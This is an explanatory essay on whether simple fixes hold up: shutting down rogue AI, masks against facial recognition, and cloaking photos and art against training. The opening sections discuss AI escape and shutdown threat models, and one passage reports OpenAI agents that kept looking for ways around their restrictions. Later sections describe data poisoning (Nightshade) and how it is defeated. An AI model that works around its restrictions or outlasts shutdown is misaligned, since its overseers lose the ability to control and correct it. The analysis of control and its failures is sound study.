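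A company can easily shut down copies of a model that run on servers it controls. It cannot shut down every copy of a model whose weights it has published, because anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. This problem arises even if no model is stolen or copies itself. OpenAI expects that many models from elsewhere, including open-source ones, will soon match the capabilities of its escaped agents, and it would have no way to shut those models down.

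The closest precedent is the effort to shut down botnets, networks of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. Authorities and companies have spent years trying to disable the malicious software on machines they don't own.

Conficker, a program that began spreading in late 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Each copy regularly checked a changing list of web addresses for new instructions. Companies and researchers formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked those addresses before the program's author could use them. In its own review, the group wrote that its biggest success was keeping the author from taking control of the infected computers, and that its biggest failure was being unable to clean them.

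Something similar happened in 2014, when the US Justice Department and foreign partners seized control of GameOver Zeus, a network of infected computers that criminals used to steal from bank accounts. About five weeks later, the department reported that nearly all the active infected machines were no longer under the criminals' control. But the number of infected machines had fallen by only 31%, and researchers were already seeing a new variant.

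In January 2021, police in eight countries took over the servers of the Emotet malware network, in an operation that Europol helped coordinate. In April, they used that access to remove the program from infected computers. By November, researchers saw Emotet spreading again. Some of the people behind it were still free and could rebuild it.

Defenders have often managed to cut infected machines off from their controllers, at least for a while. Removing the copies of the malware has usually taken much longer, and a takedown may not last if somebody can and wants to rebuild the network. The takedowns were still worth doing, since months without a criminal network spare many victims.

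A rogue AI would be easier to stop than a botnet in some ways and harder in others. Botnet software is small and runs unnoticed on a home computer, while a large AI model needs far more computing power, so it would have fewer places to hide. But most botnet software waits for orders, which is why cutting off its controllers works so well. A capable AI could act without orders, so this step, usually the most successful part of a takedown, might help the least. The growing skill of AI models at hacking would make the rest of the takedown harder.

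In a RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered three ways the United States might respond to an extreme case on short notice and without help from other countries. He assumed that the AI threatened a catastrophe, could keep running without human maintenance, and had spread around the world or was about to.

The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the resulting electromagnetic pulses damage the electronics the AI runs on. Vermeer estimates that strongly affecting a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. Even then, nobody knows how much would break. A building with metal siding and no windows weakens the pulse tenfold, and the large computing centers that would be the main targets may be especially well shielded. The attack could also cripple the power grids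 people need to respond, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

The second option is to shut down the internet. One approach is to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations operate its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, which makes this the more manageable route. But other servers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. The system also exists mainly because people can't remember long strings of numbers, and a capable AI could use the numbers directly.

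Interrupting internet routing would require controlling most of the big backbone providers at once, many of them outside the United States. Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still, since it has more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to organize its removal without the internet.

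The third option is to use other software against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete its copies. The defenders would have one advantage, because they could give their program whole data centers while the rogue AI would have to run on machines it had broken into. But a program under tight human control might be too constrained to win, and a freer one might become a second threat. Vermeer considered these tools highly speculative, though more likely to work than the other options.

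Vermeer concludes that existing tools may offer no effective answer to a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centers, so his conclusion doesn't prove that unplugging can't work. He says such measures would probably be better than a nuclear pulse where authorities can identify specific targets. The study covers the options that remain after ordinary shutdown has failed, and they are bad enough to justify a lot of effort to keep ordinary shutdown possible.

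### Bearing the cost

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. OpenAI ran the service, so it could remove the model without having to track down copies. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, after an overwhelming number of requests from paying users to bring it back.

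OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to another model, and that some preferred GPT-4o's manner. It set a new retirement date of February 13, 2026. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose the model on a given day, though that was probably still hundreds of thousands of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold. Critics had called one version of GPT-4o so agreeable that it was close to sycophantic, and that agreeableness may have helped make the model hard to withdraw.

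This time OpenAI went ahead, about six months after its first attempt, but it removed the model only from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says developers could still use it in their own products.

OpenAI might still have been able to shut down a dangerous model. It was only updating a product line, and evidence of serious danger would have given it much better reasons to ignore complaints. But such evidence is often unclear at first, and a company would then have to weigh a possible harm against the anger of its customers. Customers' dependence on the model was enough to undo the shutdown in a day, even though it was quite mild and, as far as the public record shows, no hospital or power station was at stake.

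The US government provided a test with heavier users later that February, when President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Defense One's *Trump directs government to 'immediately cease' using Anthropic technology* (2026) describes Claude as widely used on the Pentagon's classified and unclassified networks. FedScoop found civilian agencies using it too, with Commerce Department staff writing analytical reports and an Energy Department laboratory trying it out for coding.

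President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but allowed six months to phase it out. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety* describes the six months as an exception for the Pentagon, which had already built Claude into military platforms, while other outlets report that it also applied to other agencies using the technology. Some agencies needed much less time. By the following Monday, the State Department had moved its internal chatbot to an OpenAI model and the Federal Housing Finance Agency was ending its use of Anthropic's products, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*, which draws on Reuters reporting.

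Six months is the time the government allowed, and the Pentagon may have needed more or less. The order arose from a dispute over contract terms, and officials who believed Claude was about to cause a disaster would presumably have moved faster and accepted more disruption. Still, the government was plainly willing to accept some disruption, and it didn't expect the heaviest user to stop at once. Replacing a chatbot took a weekend, but to replace a component built into other systems, engineers have to change and retest those systems.

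The State Department's replacement was GPT-4.1, a model that OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT two weeks earlier. The model was old but available, which was evidently good enough for an office chatbot.

### Keeping the plug within reach

People who say "just unplug it" are right about a large class of systems. If a model's weights have never left its provider's data centers, the provider can stop serving it, as companies did several times in 2025 and 2026. A government could also cut the power to a known building. The useful work is in making sure these options remain available as the systems become more capable and more people rely on them.

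Part of that work concerns the models' own behavior. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models, described that month in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules. The second requirement would have been relevant to OpenAI's agents, which kept looking for ways around their restrictions when they could not solve their assigned problems. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. A written rule also has the limitation Conitzer described, because the company still has to train the model to follow it and find out whether the training worked.

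Planning can make the other steps easier. Vermeer assumed a government acting alone at short notice, and concluded that agreements made with partners before a crisis would allow local and regional responses that do far less damage. Companies could also agree in advance on who may stop a system and on what evidence, as OpenAI has begun to do with its 30-minute rule.

Safe fallback is a proposal for limiting the disruption caused by shutting down an AI system. Anyone who provides an AI service for an important task would need a tested plan for switching quickly to something weaker but more trustworthy, often an older model and sometimes ordinary software or human staff. Hospitals keep backup generators for the same reason. Suppose a company uses an advanced model to watch for intruders on its network, and the provider receives credible reports that copies of the model are helping to plan an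 attack. The provider would send the company's requests to an older model and look more closely for misuse, while the company put extra human experts on call. The advanced model could return once the provider had found and fixed the fault.

The proposal relies on regulators to require such plans because developers may not invest enough in them voluntarily. Developers earn money by keeping a system running, while other people would suffer much of the harm from a catastrophe. A fallback also makes it easier to act on weak evidence, since a false alarm would mean a few hours of poorer service instead of a complete outage.

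A fallback can also fail. If an older model learned from the same flawed data, it may share the fault that caused the shutdown. If the fallback is human staff, they may have forgotten how to do the work or been laid off. A backup model that nobody has used for a year may no longer work with the software around it. The easiest way to find these problems is to switch to the fallback as a test when demand is low.

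## Does wearing a mask defeat facial recognition?

A face mask hides much of what facial recognition software uses to identify people, and in 2020 masks defeated many programs that worked well on bare faces. The best programs can now recognize masked people who stand still and look at the camera. A mask may still prevent a stranger from identifying someone with a public search tool. A person can also wear a mask without anyone's help, whereas using an off switch requires the cooperation of whoever runs the machine.

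### How the software recognizes a face

Facial recognition software first has to find a face in the picture. It then turns the face into a list of numbers called a template. Modern programs learn from large collections of photos to produce similar templates for photos of the same person and different templates for different people. The software compares the new template with a stored one and reports a match if their similarity score is above a threshold the operator has chosen.

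A mask can interfere at any of these stages. The software may fail to detect the face, see too little of it to make a template, or make one that scores too low against the same person's bare face. The operator can lower the threshold to match more masked people, but this also produces more false matches.

How much this matters depends on the task. In a one-to-one check, such as unlocking a phone or passing through a passport gate, the software compares one face with one stored photo, and the person usually wants them to match. A one-to-many search compares a face with everyone on a list, and the person may not know it is happening.

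Suppose a police camera checks 50,000 passers-by against a watchlist of 10,000 people, making 500 million comparisons. If the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000, which might be acceptable at a passport gate, it will produce 5,000 false matches. To get down to five, the operator has to cut the rate to one in 100 million by requiring a much higher similarity score for a match. Masked faces already tend to score lower, so they are the most likely to fall below the new threshold. A mask should therefore protect people better in a crowd search than a one-to-one test of the same software would suggest.

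### What happened when everyone wore masks

When people began wearing masks in 2020 to avoid COVID-19, facial recognition developers faced a problem that none of them had planned for. NIST, the US government's standards laboratory, measured the effect using about 1 million photos from immigration applications and 5.2 million photos of travelers at the border. Its researchers used software to draw masks on the border photos, then tested how well each algorithm could tell whether a masked traveler and a barefaced applicant were the same person.

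The first study, in July 2020, tested 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic took hold. Without masks, the best algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of pairs of photos of the same person. With masks, the best failed on about 5% of pairs, and many otherwise competent algorithms failed on 20% to 50%.

In November 2020, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka) added 65 newer algorithms, for a total of 152. The best algorithms now had error rates between 2.4% and 5% on masked faces. NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces* likens this to the technology's accuracy on unmasked faces in 2017.

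Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects* reports newer NIST results, from December 2023. The company sells facial recognition software and advertises its own third place in the masked test, but the figures in the last row below are for the leading competitors.

| Results | Algorithms tested | Best miss rate, bare face | Best miss rate, masked face | Strangers wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
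| July 2020 | 89 | about 0.3% | about 5% | 1 in 100,000 |
| November 2020 | 152 | 0.3% to 0.5% | 2.4% to 5% | 1 in 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 263 | 0.13% | 0.60% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

By the end of 2023, the best software missed fewer masked people than the best software of 2020 had, even though the test was ten times stricter about mistaking one stranger for another. A mask still made a miss between four and five times as likely, but the miss rate without a mask was only 0.13%, so the software missed less than 1% of masked people.

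The change between July and November 2020 is easy to overstate, because the best software was fairly tolerant of masks before anyone had reason to work on the problem, and much of the improvement came from developers who had been doing badly. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) showed in a conference talk that October, *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks*, that one algorithm from before the pandemic missed only 2.4% of faces in a mask of medium height. Another missed 1% of bare faces but 43% of masked ones. One developer's miss rate fell from 43% to 5% by July 2020. The median improved by only around a quarter, and some of the newer algorithms that did well on bare faces still missed 10% to 40% of masked ones.

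In security terms, the July study was a static test of masks, since none of the software had been built to recognize masked faces. The November study was closer to an adaptive test, because NIST had told developers about its plans and invited them to submit software designed for masked faces. NIST did not ask which developers had done this, so the tenfold improvements some of them made are good evidence of adaptation but not proof.

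The adaptation can be simple. Ngan and colleagues describe one possible design, in which the software first checks whether the person is wearing a mask. If so, it makes a template from only the area around the eyes and compares it with a template of the same area from the stored photo. Developers had commercial reasons to adapt their software, since customers wanted phones and passport gates that worked during the pandemic.

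### From a passport gate to a street

Everyone in the NIST photos was cooperating. The travelers were mostly looking into a nearby webcam to get through a border. A street camera may see a person from above, in bad light, half turned away, for a second or two. NIST didn't test those conditions. It also ran only one-to-one comparisons, which it says give a first indication of what would happen in a larger search.

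The masks were also drawings in a single flat color, which software fitted to each face. A real mask slips, and a dark one can upset a camera's exposure. NIST didn't study glasses combined with masks, or the human analysts who sometimes correct the software's mistakes before a search. Most of the camera problems would probably help the person in the mask, while a skilled analyst would help the police, and the studies give no way to estimate the net effect.

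People on a street may also pass several cameras. If each camera missed a masked person 40% of the time and the misses were independent, someone who passed five cameras would escape all of them only 1% of the time. But the misses may well be connected. NIST warns that a masked traveler rejected by a gate may gain nothing from trying again, because the fault can lie in how the algorithm treats that face. For the same reason, a masked person missed by one street camera may be missed by the others too.

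Masks can also lead to other people being misidentified. When both the new photo and the stored one showed a masked face, most algorithms wrongly matched strangers 10 to 100 times as often. A database that fills up with masked faces is therefore less useful to the police and more dangerous to people who look similar above the nose.

### "Little point"

In August 2026, after a summer of protests in which some demonstrators covered their faces, the Scottish Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, asked for more power to remove masks. Its general secretary, David Kennedy, said there was "little point" in spending millions of pounds on live facial recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera, if criminals could cover their faces. Scottish Legal News' *Police call for powers to remove face coverings* reports that Police Scotland was still preparing a business case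 for the technology, which around 13 forces in England and Wales already used.

Kennedy's remark is a dismissal from the other side that relies on a simple fix. Its weakest premise is that the people the police want will wear masks.

Many wanted people don't wear masks. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including arrests of suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, is promoting the technology, and an arrest count doesn't show how many wanted people walked past unrecognized. Still, the 173 people arrested were presumably out shopping or going to work with their faces showing. Wearing a mask every day for years in case there is a camera nearby takes more discipline than wearing one to a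 riot.

Kennedy's case is stronger for a riot, because people who expect trouble can plan for it and need the mask only for an afternoon. But he was asking for a legal power, so he had a reason to emphasize how well masks work. His statement is evidence that officers find masks a nuisance, but it doesn't measure how often masks defeat the software.

### Taking the mask off by law

England and Wales already had a legal answer to the problem that Kennedy described. A 1994 law let police authorize officers in a particular area to order people to remove anything they were wearing mainly to hide their identity. *Legislating against concealing identity at protests* (Whetton, 2025) gives the penalty for refusing as up to a month in prison or a £1,000 fine.

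Protesters found a way around this. The government's factsheet on the new law, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says people could obey the order, move to a new area and put the mask back on. This is displacement over a street or two, and it needed no technical skill.

Since June 29, 2026, wearing a mask has itself been an offense in areas that police designate. An officer ranked inspector or above can designate a place for 24 hours if a protest there is likely to involve crime, and police can extend this to 48 hours. The maximum penalty is a month in prison, a £1,000 fine, or both. People who cover their faces for health, religion or work have a defense. But according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide from the civil liberties group Liberty, this defense applies only after an arrest or when prosecutors decide on a charge. Police can therefore still arrest a woman for wearing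 a niqab.

Police soon used the new powers. AFP's *Masks banned at planned UK protests* reported a ban covering an anti-immigration rally and a counterdemonstration in southern England. On October 25, the Metropolitan Police authorized the powers for part of London, where officers could order people to remove face coverings and could seize them, according to Cedar News' *London Police Authorise Face-Covering Removal Powers for Sunday’s Events* (2026). Nottingham approved its own restriction, aimed at the intimidating use of face coverings, according to West Bridgford Wire's *Nottingham face-covering restriction approved to start on 15 September* (2026).

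Inside such an area, wearing a mask now attracts police attention. Anyone arrested for wearing one will probably have to give a name at the police station, which the mask was supposed to prevent. The law on protests doesn't prohibit masks outside the area, which covers a few streets, or after 48 hours. Within those limits, the police can counter masks without any new engineering.

American mask bans are much older than facial recognition. New York passed one in the 1840s, after bands of disguised tenants terrorized landlords in the Hudson Valley, and police were still using it to arrest Occupy Wall Street protesters in 2011. The Marshall Project's *The Real Problem With Banning Masks at Protests* counted at least 18 states that had passed some kind of ban by late 2024. Many of these bans date from campaigns against the Ku Klux Klan. New York repealed its statewide law during the pandemic,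 but Nassau County, on Long Island, later passed a local one. Within weeks, police there arrested a 26-year-old protester and charged him only with covering his face with a keffiyeh, a scarf associated with support for Palestinians.

Hannah Meyers of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, supports mask bans and reasonably argues that police who can see faces have less need for more invasive surveillance. Opponents answer that police already have and use those invasive methods, so a ban mainly helps private harassers. Which side is right depends on whether police would use the methods less if fewer people wore masks, and a ban doesn't require police to cut back.

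### Identifying someone without a face

A mask doesn't hide the other traces people leave. Police can look up the number plates of cars parked near a protest. They can get phone location data from companies, or identify nearby phones with a device that imitates a phone mast. A tattoo can identify someone, and software can try to recognize a person's gait. The Marshall Project likens gait to a fingerprint, but that probably overstates how reliably software can recognize it in footage of a crowd in winter coats.

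People also identify themselves. Kristen Sotakoun finds strangers' personal details online, with their permission, to show them how exposed they are. She worked out one person's real name and birthday from a TikTok account, even though the person was wearing a mask in the profile picture. She says the weak point is often a relative who posts everything.

A mask still helps despite these other routes. Searching for a face is quick, and an officer can do it without knowing anything else about the person. Tracing a phone may require a request to a company and, in some places, a warrant. If the police have 200 people to identify and the slower methods take a day each, a mask may keep most of the people who did nothing serious from being identified, because nobody will spend a day on them. It offers much less protection to someone the police badly want to find. Protesters can block some of the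 other routes too, but that means giving up things that are useful at a protest, such as a working phone.

A mask that doesn't stop the police from identifying someone might still protect that person from an online mob. The Marshall Project's reporter tried PimEyes, a search engine that anyone can pay to use, on photos of himself. With his face bare, it almost instantly found conference pictures and a high school yearbook. With a mask on, it found only other masked people with similar skin tones. He tested just one search engine on one person, but an angry stranger would run the same kind of search. Clearview AI, which serves only police and governments, advertises that its software can identify people in masks.

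### Drawing the missing half of the face

That protection was already weakening by 2025. In the United States, agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had begun wearing masks during arrests. The agency says the masks are for safety, while critics see them as a way to avoid accountability. Ng described in *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?* how Dominick Skinner, an activist in the Netherlands, set out to name the agents. In this case, the masked agents are the defenders and the activists are the attackers.

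Skinner's group used AI to guess from a screenshot what a masked officer's whole face might look like, and volunteers then ran the generated face through search engines such as PimEyes. He estimated that they had publicly identified at least 20 officers. The activists didn't need a better search engine, because the AI step supplied the kind of unmasked face that existing ones were good at finding.

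Skinner said about 60% of the results led to the wrong person. He also said volunteers checked each match by another process before publishing a name. ICE did not comment on whether the published names were right. With so many wrong results, the check has to be very accurate. Suppose 100 searches give 40 correct matches and 60 wrong ones, and the volunteers keep every correct match and catch 90% of the wrong ones. They would publish 46 names, and six of them, or 13%, would belong to the wrong people.

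A 2019 Georgetown University study had already found American police departments using a similar method, running altered photos and artists' sketches through facial recognition. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the practice "rather unreliable" because the software is no longer scanning a real face.

In January 2026, a much cruder version caused harm. An ICE agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good, 37. The agent wore a mask in witnesses' videos, and people on X asked the platform's chatbot, Grok, to remove it. Grok produced a picture of a man's face, which spread online with a name whose origin nobody could establish. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that at least two men with that name, neither connected to the shooting, became targets of public anger. One owned a gun shop in Missouri and woke up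 to find his Facebook page under attack. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) confirmed that the pictures were fakes made from the video.

An image generator cannot recover a chin that the camera didn't capture, so it fills the gap with something plausible. An expert told NPR that such tools tend to invent facial details. Skinner's group treated the invented face as a lead and expected most leads to be wrong, while the people sharing Grok's picture treated it as a photograph. In both cases, a mistake would harm someone who wore no mask and wasn't at the scene.

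In response, some Democrats in Congress proposed requiring ICE agents to identify themselves clearly, which would make the masks pointless. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, proposed making it a crime to publish a federal officer's name in order to obstruct an investigation. Her proposal would not restrict masks. Laperruque preferred to let everyone, including officers, have their personal details removed from the internet, so that someone who knew their name could find out less about them.

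### Makeup and patterned clothes

Some designers have tried to confuse the software without covering the face. In 2010 the artist Adam Harvey introduced CV Dazzle, a set of hairstyles and bold makeup meant to hide a face from a detector common at the time. He has since warned that the original designs don't work against newer detectors, which rely on different features.

Patterned clothing has a similar weakness. In 2020 a team led by Kaidi Xu designed a T-shirt pattern to stop one program from detecting that a person was there. It worked 74% of the time when the researchers added it to video digitally, and 57% of the time when people wore real shirts, which wrinkle and stretch as the wearer moves. An earlier pattern, which didn't allow for moving cloth, worked 18% of the time. These are good results, but the designers knew the program and nobody had retrained it. A shopper who buys such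 a shirt doesn't know which program a camera runs or when its owner last updated it.

A distinctive pattern can also make someone who always wears the same mask easier to pick out. Somebody suggested to NIST that software might use the print as a clue. NIST said it did not want to encourage this, but a human analyst looking through footage could do it without software.

### Which camera, which opponent, and for how long

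At a passport gate, a mask is now a small obstacle to facial recognition, and the operator can always ask the person to take it off. The effect of a mask is harder to judge with a live police camera on a street. The system normally checks faces only against a watchlist, so most passers-by gain nothing from a mask at that moment, though people on the list may gain quite a lot. The British government plans a law that would let police use facial recognition only where they believe wanted people might be. If the law works as intended, it will protect ordinary shoppers from these cameras better than masks would, with much less effort on their part.

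A mask that defeats facial recognition when a photo is taken may not do so later. The wearer can't change the mask in the photo, but anyone who keeps the photo can search it again with each new version of the software. People who alter their photos before posting them online have the same problem.

The developer whose miss rate fell from 43% to 5% shows how quickly this can happen. If 1,000 masked people had been photographed in early 2020, under conditions as good as those in the NIST test, the older software would have missed 430 of them. The newer software, run on the same photos a few months later, would have missed 50. About 380 people would have lost their protection without doing anything differently.

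A protester who wants to avoid harassment that day may only need a mask to work until the evening. Someone who fears prosecution, or a different government in five years, is relying on the software not improving enough to identify them from old footage. The Home Office says that from 2027, police in England and Wales will be able to start using a new algorithm for searching recorded images. They could then search again through any surviving footage of the masked protests of 2026.

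## Can people protect their photos and art by altering them before posting?

Altering photos and art before posting can protect them for a while against the software that the protection tool was designed to fool, but newer software may defeat the protection later.

The usual method for photos of faces is cloaking. It changes a photo's pixels so slightly that people hardly notice, but in a way that makes a model trained on the photo learn the wrong features. Researchers at the University of Chicago released a free cloaking program called Fawkes in 2020, and people had downloaded it more than 500,000 times by April 2021. The defender is the person posting the photos, and the attacker is a company such as Clearview AI, which collects photos without permission to build a face search.

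### How a cloak works

A cloak tries to make a large change in a face's template (the list of numbers that the software compares) while changing the picture very little. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, write the ideal cloak δ for a photo x as the solution to this problem:

maximize Dist(Φ(x), Φ(x + δ)), subject to |δ| < ρ

Φ(x) is the list of numbers for the photo, Dist is the distance between two lists, and ρ limits how visible the change can be. In practice, Fawkes picks a photo of someone who looks very different and moves the numbers toward that person's, which makes the search easier. In the paper's illustration, the user is Gwyneth Paltrow and the target is Patrick Dempsey. A model trained on Paltrow's cloaked photos links her name to the wrong features. When a street camera later takes an ordinary picture of her, the model matches her real face to someone else's name.

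In a small experiment, Fawkes's strongest cloaks worked every time against commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Megvii. Weaker ones worked 34% of the time on Amazon's service and never on Megvii's. Blurring and compressing the photos did not defeat the cloaks. Uncloaked photos were a bigger problem, because friends, employers and newspapers also post pictures. The success rate fell below 39% once more than 15% of a person's photos in the training data were uncloaked. Shan and colleagues suggested posting more cloaked photos to outnumber the uncloaked ones, and wrote that they were "under no illusion" that Fawkes was future-proof.

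Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said it was too late for a tool like Fawkes because the company already had billions of photos, and that Clearview could use Fawkes to improve its own model. Ben Zhao, who helped make Fawkes, replied in an article from the University of Chicago's computer science department that training on cloaked photos "does not work against a poisoning attack" (one that spoils training data), because the company would not know which photos were cloaked.

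### Training against the cloak, or waiting

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested that claim on FaceScrub, which has more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. For each of 20 celebrities in turn, they cloaked 70% of the person's photos, treating those as the ones posted online, and left everyone else's alone. They then measured how often a model misidentified the person in the remaining, uncloaked photos, and averaged the results. They tested two versions of Fawkes, as well as LowKey, a similar tool that had cut the accuracy of Amazon's and Microsoft's services to below 1%, according to *LowKey* (Cherepanova, 2021).

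The cloaks worked fairly well against an ordinary model, which misidentified people who used them 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for people who didn't.

The researchers then acted as a company that knew about the tools. They got around Zhao's objection by running photos of other celebrities through Fawkes and LowKey themselves, so they knew which copies were cloaked. They trained a model to produce similar numbers for the cloaked and original versions, and the model also worked on cloaked photos of new people. Error rates fell to between 5% and 8% for everyone, cloaked or not, according to ICLR Blogposts' *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*. A separate program could spot cloaked photos almost perfectly, which creates a new risk if the police take an interest in people who try to hide.

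A company could also wait for better software. The study's public code, ftramer's *FaceCure*, includes results for one celebrity, given as the share of ordinary photos in which the model failed to recognize him.

| What the company does | Fawkes 1.0 | LowKey |
|---|---|---|
| Uses an older model | 97% | 94% |
| Trains against the tools | 3% | 3% |
| Switches to MagFace, a face recognition model from March 2021 | 0% | 100% |
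| Switches to a version of CLIP, an OpenAI image model from January 2021 | not given | 24% |

Across all 20 celebrities, the adapted CLIP model had an error rate of 16% on photos altered with LowKey, about double its rate on unprotected photos, so LowKey still provided a little protection.

The dates weaken this as evidence about waiting. The original Fawkes, from July 2020, failed against MagFace, but it also failed against models that existed before it. Fawkes 1.0 came out in April 2021, a month after MagFace, and LowKey appeared in the same month as CLIP. These results mainly show that a cloak can fail against a model its designers didn't plan for, and they can't plan for future models.

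A test on pictures of ordinary objects gives clearer evidence of how well alterations hold up over time. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered images to fool four models available in 2015, so that the right answer was almost never among those models' top five guesses. By that measure, another model from December 2015 got 36% of the altered images right. On the same images, a model from 2018 got 79% right and one from October 2020 got 86%, compared with 97% on unaltered images.

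### Why updating the tool doesn't rescue old photos

In early 2021, the Fawkes team noticed that Microsoft's service had begun to recognize people despite some of Fawkes's cloaks. The team updated Fawkes, and it worked again. Emily Wenger, who helped create Fawkes, called this "another cat-and-mouse arms race" in Behance's *How to stop AI from recognizing your face in selfies*, a repost of an MIT Technology Review article.

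Radiya-Dixit and colleagues deny that photo cloaking is an arms race, because the two sides can't both keep responding. They describe the usual test of a cloak as a static game, in which the owner cloaks some photos, the company trains a model on them, and the game ends with a test on a new photo. In real life the game repeats. In each round, the owner posts more photos, and the company adds them to the ones it already has and can choose a new training method. A cloak from round 1 therefore has to work against every method the company uses from that round on.

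Once the company finds a method that beats the old cloaks, it can ignore newer photos. Faces change slowly enough that a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognize them at 30. In tests, one model was wrong every time when all of a person's photos had the updated Fawkes cloak, but only 6% of the time when half had the original cloak instead.

Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 20% chance that a new model will defeat a given cloak. The cloak then has an 80% chance of lasting one year, a 33% chance of lasting five and an 11% chance of lasting ten. A better cloak would make these chances fall more slowly, but the owner still can't replace the cloak on photos that somebody has already collected.

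The company can also use only photos posted before cloaking tools existed. In the study, a single uncloaked photo was enough to break the protection. Ton-That was therefore largely right that the company could train against the tool and that it had come too late for people with old photos online.

The experiment was easier than a real search in some respects, since it used tidy photos of 530 people and only one of them was trying to avoid recognition. But it was harder in another, because it counted only the model's first guess, while police might be willing to look through 50 candidates. Giving each user's cloak a secret random element might stop companies from training against the public tool, but nobody had worked out how to do this, and it wouldn't help against a company that waits.

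Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need laws restricting facial recognition. They also worry that people who trust the cloak will post photos they would otherwise have kept offline. The paper's reviewers were reluctant to accept that no technical solution was possible, and an ICLR Blogposts article recommends technical tools as a stopgap until lawmakers catch up. "No matter which approach you use, you lose," Wenger said in a news story carried by Capetowner (2020). She wanted both tools and laws, since some people will break any law.

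Temporary protection is worth more for a photo that nobody will keep, but people usually can't know which of their photos others will keep. Fawkes was still available in early 2026, although its makers had last updated it in May 2022, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026). Anyone who uses it now relies on a cloak that predates several years of progress in image recognition.

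Someone trying to fool a live camera with makeup or patterned glasses is in a better position. The camera's owner has to choose the software before the person walks past, so the person can design a disguise against it and change the disguise if an update defeats it. This can become a real arms race. As with masks and patterned shirts, though, the person may not know which software the camera uses, and the owner may keep the footage.

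### Glaze and Nightshade

Artists have a related problem, because someone can train an image generator on a few of their pictures to imitate their style. Zhao's group built two tools for them. Glaze changes a picture so that a model detects a different style. For example, a model might treat a charcoal drawing as an oil painting, according to Cartoon Brew's *Artists Can Now Use Nightshade, A Tool That Corrupts Image-Generating AI Models*. Nightshade changes the subject that a model detects, so the model might learn from a picture of a cat as if it showed a dog. It is meant to damage the model as well as protect the picture. In an early test, 300 altered samples were enough to make a model produce a cat when asked for a dog, according to Capacity Media's *University of Chicago researchers unleash AI poison*.

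People had downloaded the two tools more than 8.8 million times by 2025. That year, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues presented a way to undo this kind of protection in *LightShed* (2025). Their program learned what the alterations look like from publicly available examples, much as the face recognition researchers had done with Fawkes. It detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy and removed the protection. The researchers' lab wrote in TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) that both tools offer "only a false sense of protection".

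Earlier tests also found weaknesses. *GuardDoor* (2025) cites two 2024 studies that found such protections fragile under ordinary image processing, although Glaze's makers found that it kept some of its effect after compression or moderate resizing. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that Glaze's alterations follow patterns that recur across pictures, which makes them easier to remove.

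When Nightshade's makers released the tool, they warned that AI companies would probably find ways around it, according to MediaNama (2024). They said their goal was to make training on unlicensed pictures more expensive, so that paying artists would be a reasonable alternative. Foerster and her colleagues said they published their method to help people build stronger tools.

Research from 2026 has mostly added to the doubts about these protections. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ready-made image models can remove them, so an attacker may not need a specialized program. It also points out that a defender has only one chance to protect an image, the same problem cloaked photos have.

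Even when first applied, the same method at the same strength protects some artworks far better than others, as Kang, Park and colleagues found in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (November 2026). Their program uses a short trial to predict how well each method will protect a particular picture. It then picks the weakest method that should protect it well enough, or warns the artist that none will. An artist could use that warning to decide what not to post, although no trial can cover imitation methods that nobody has invented yet.

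### Do the tools at least raise a scraper's costs?

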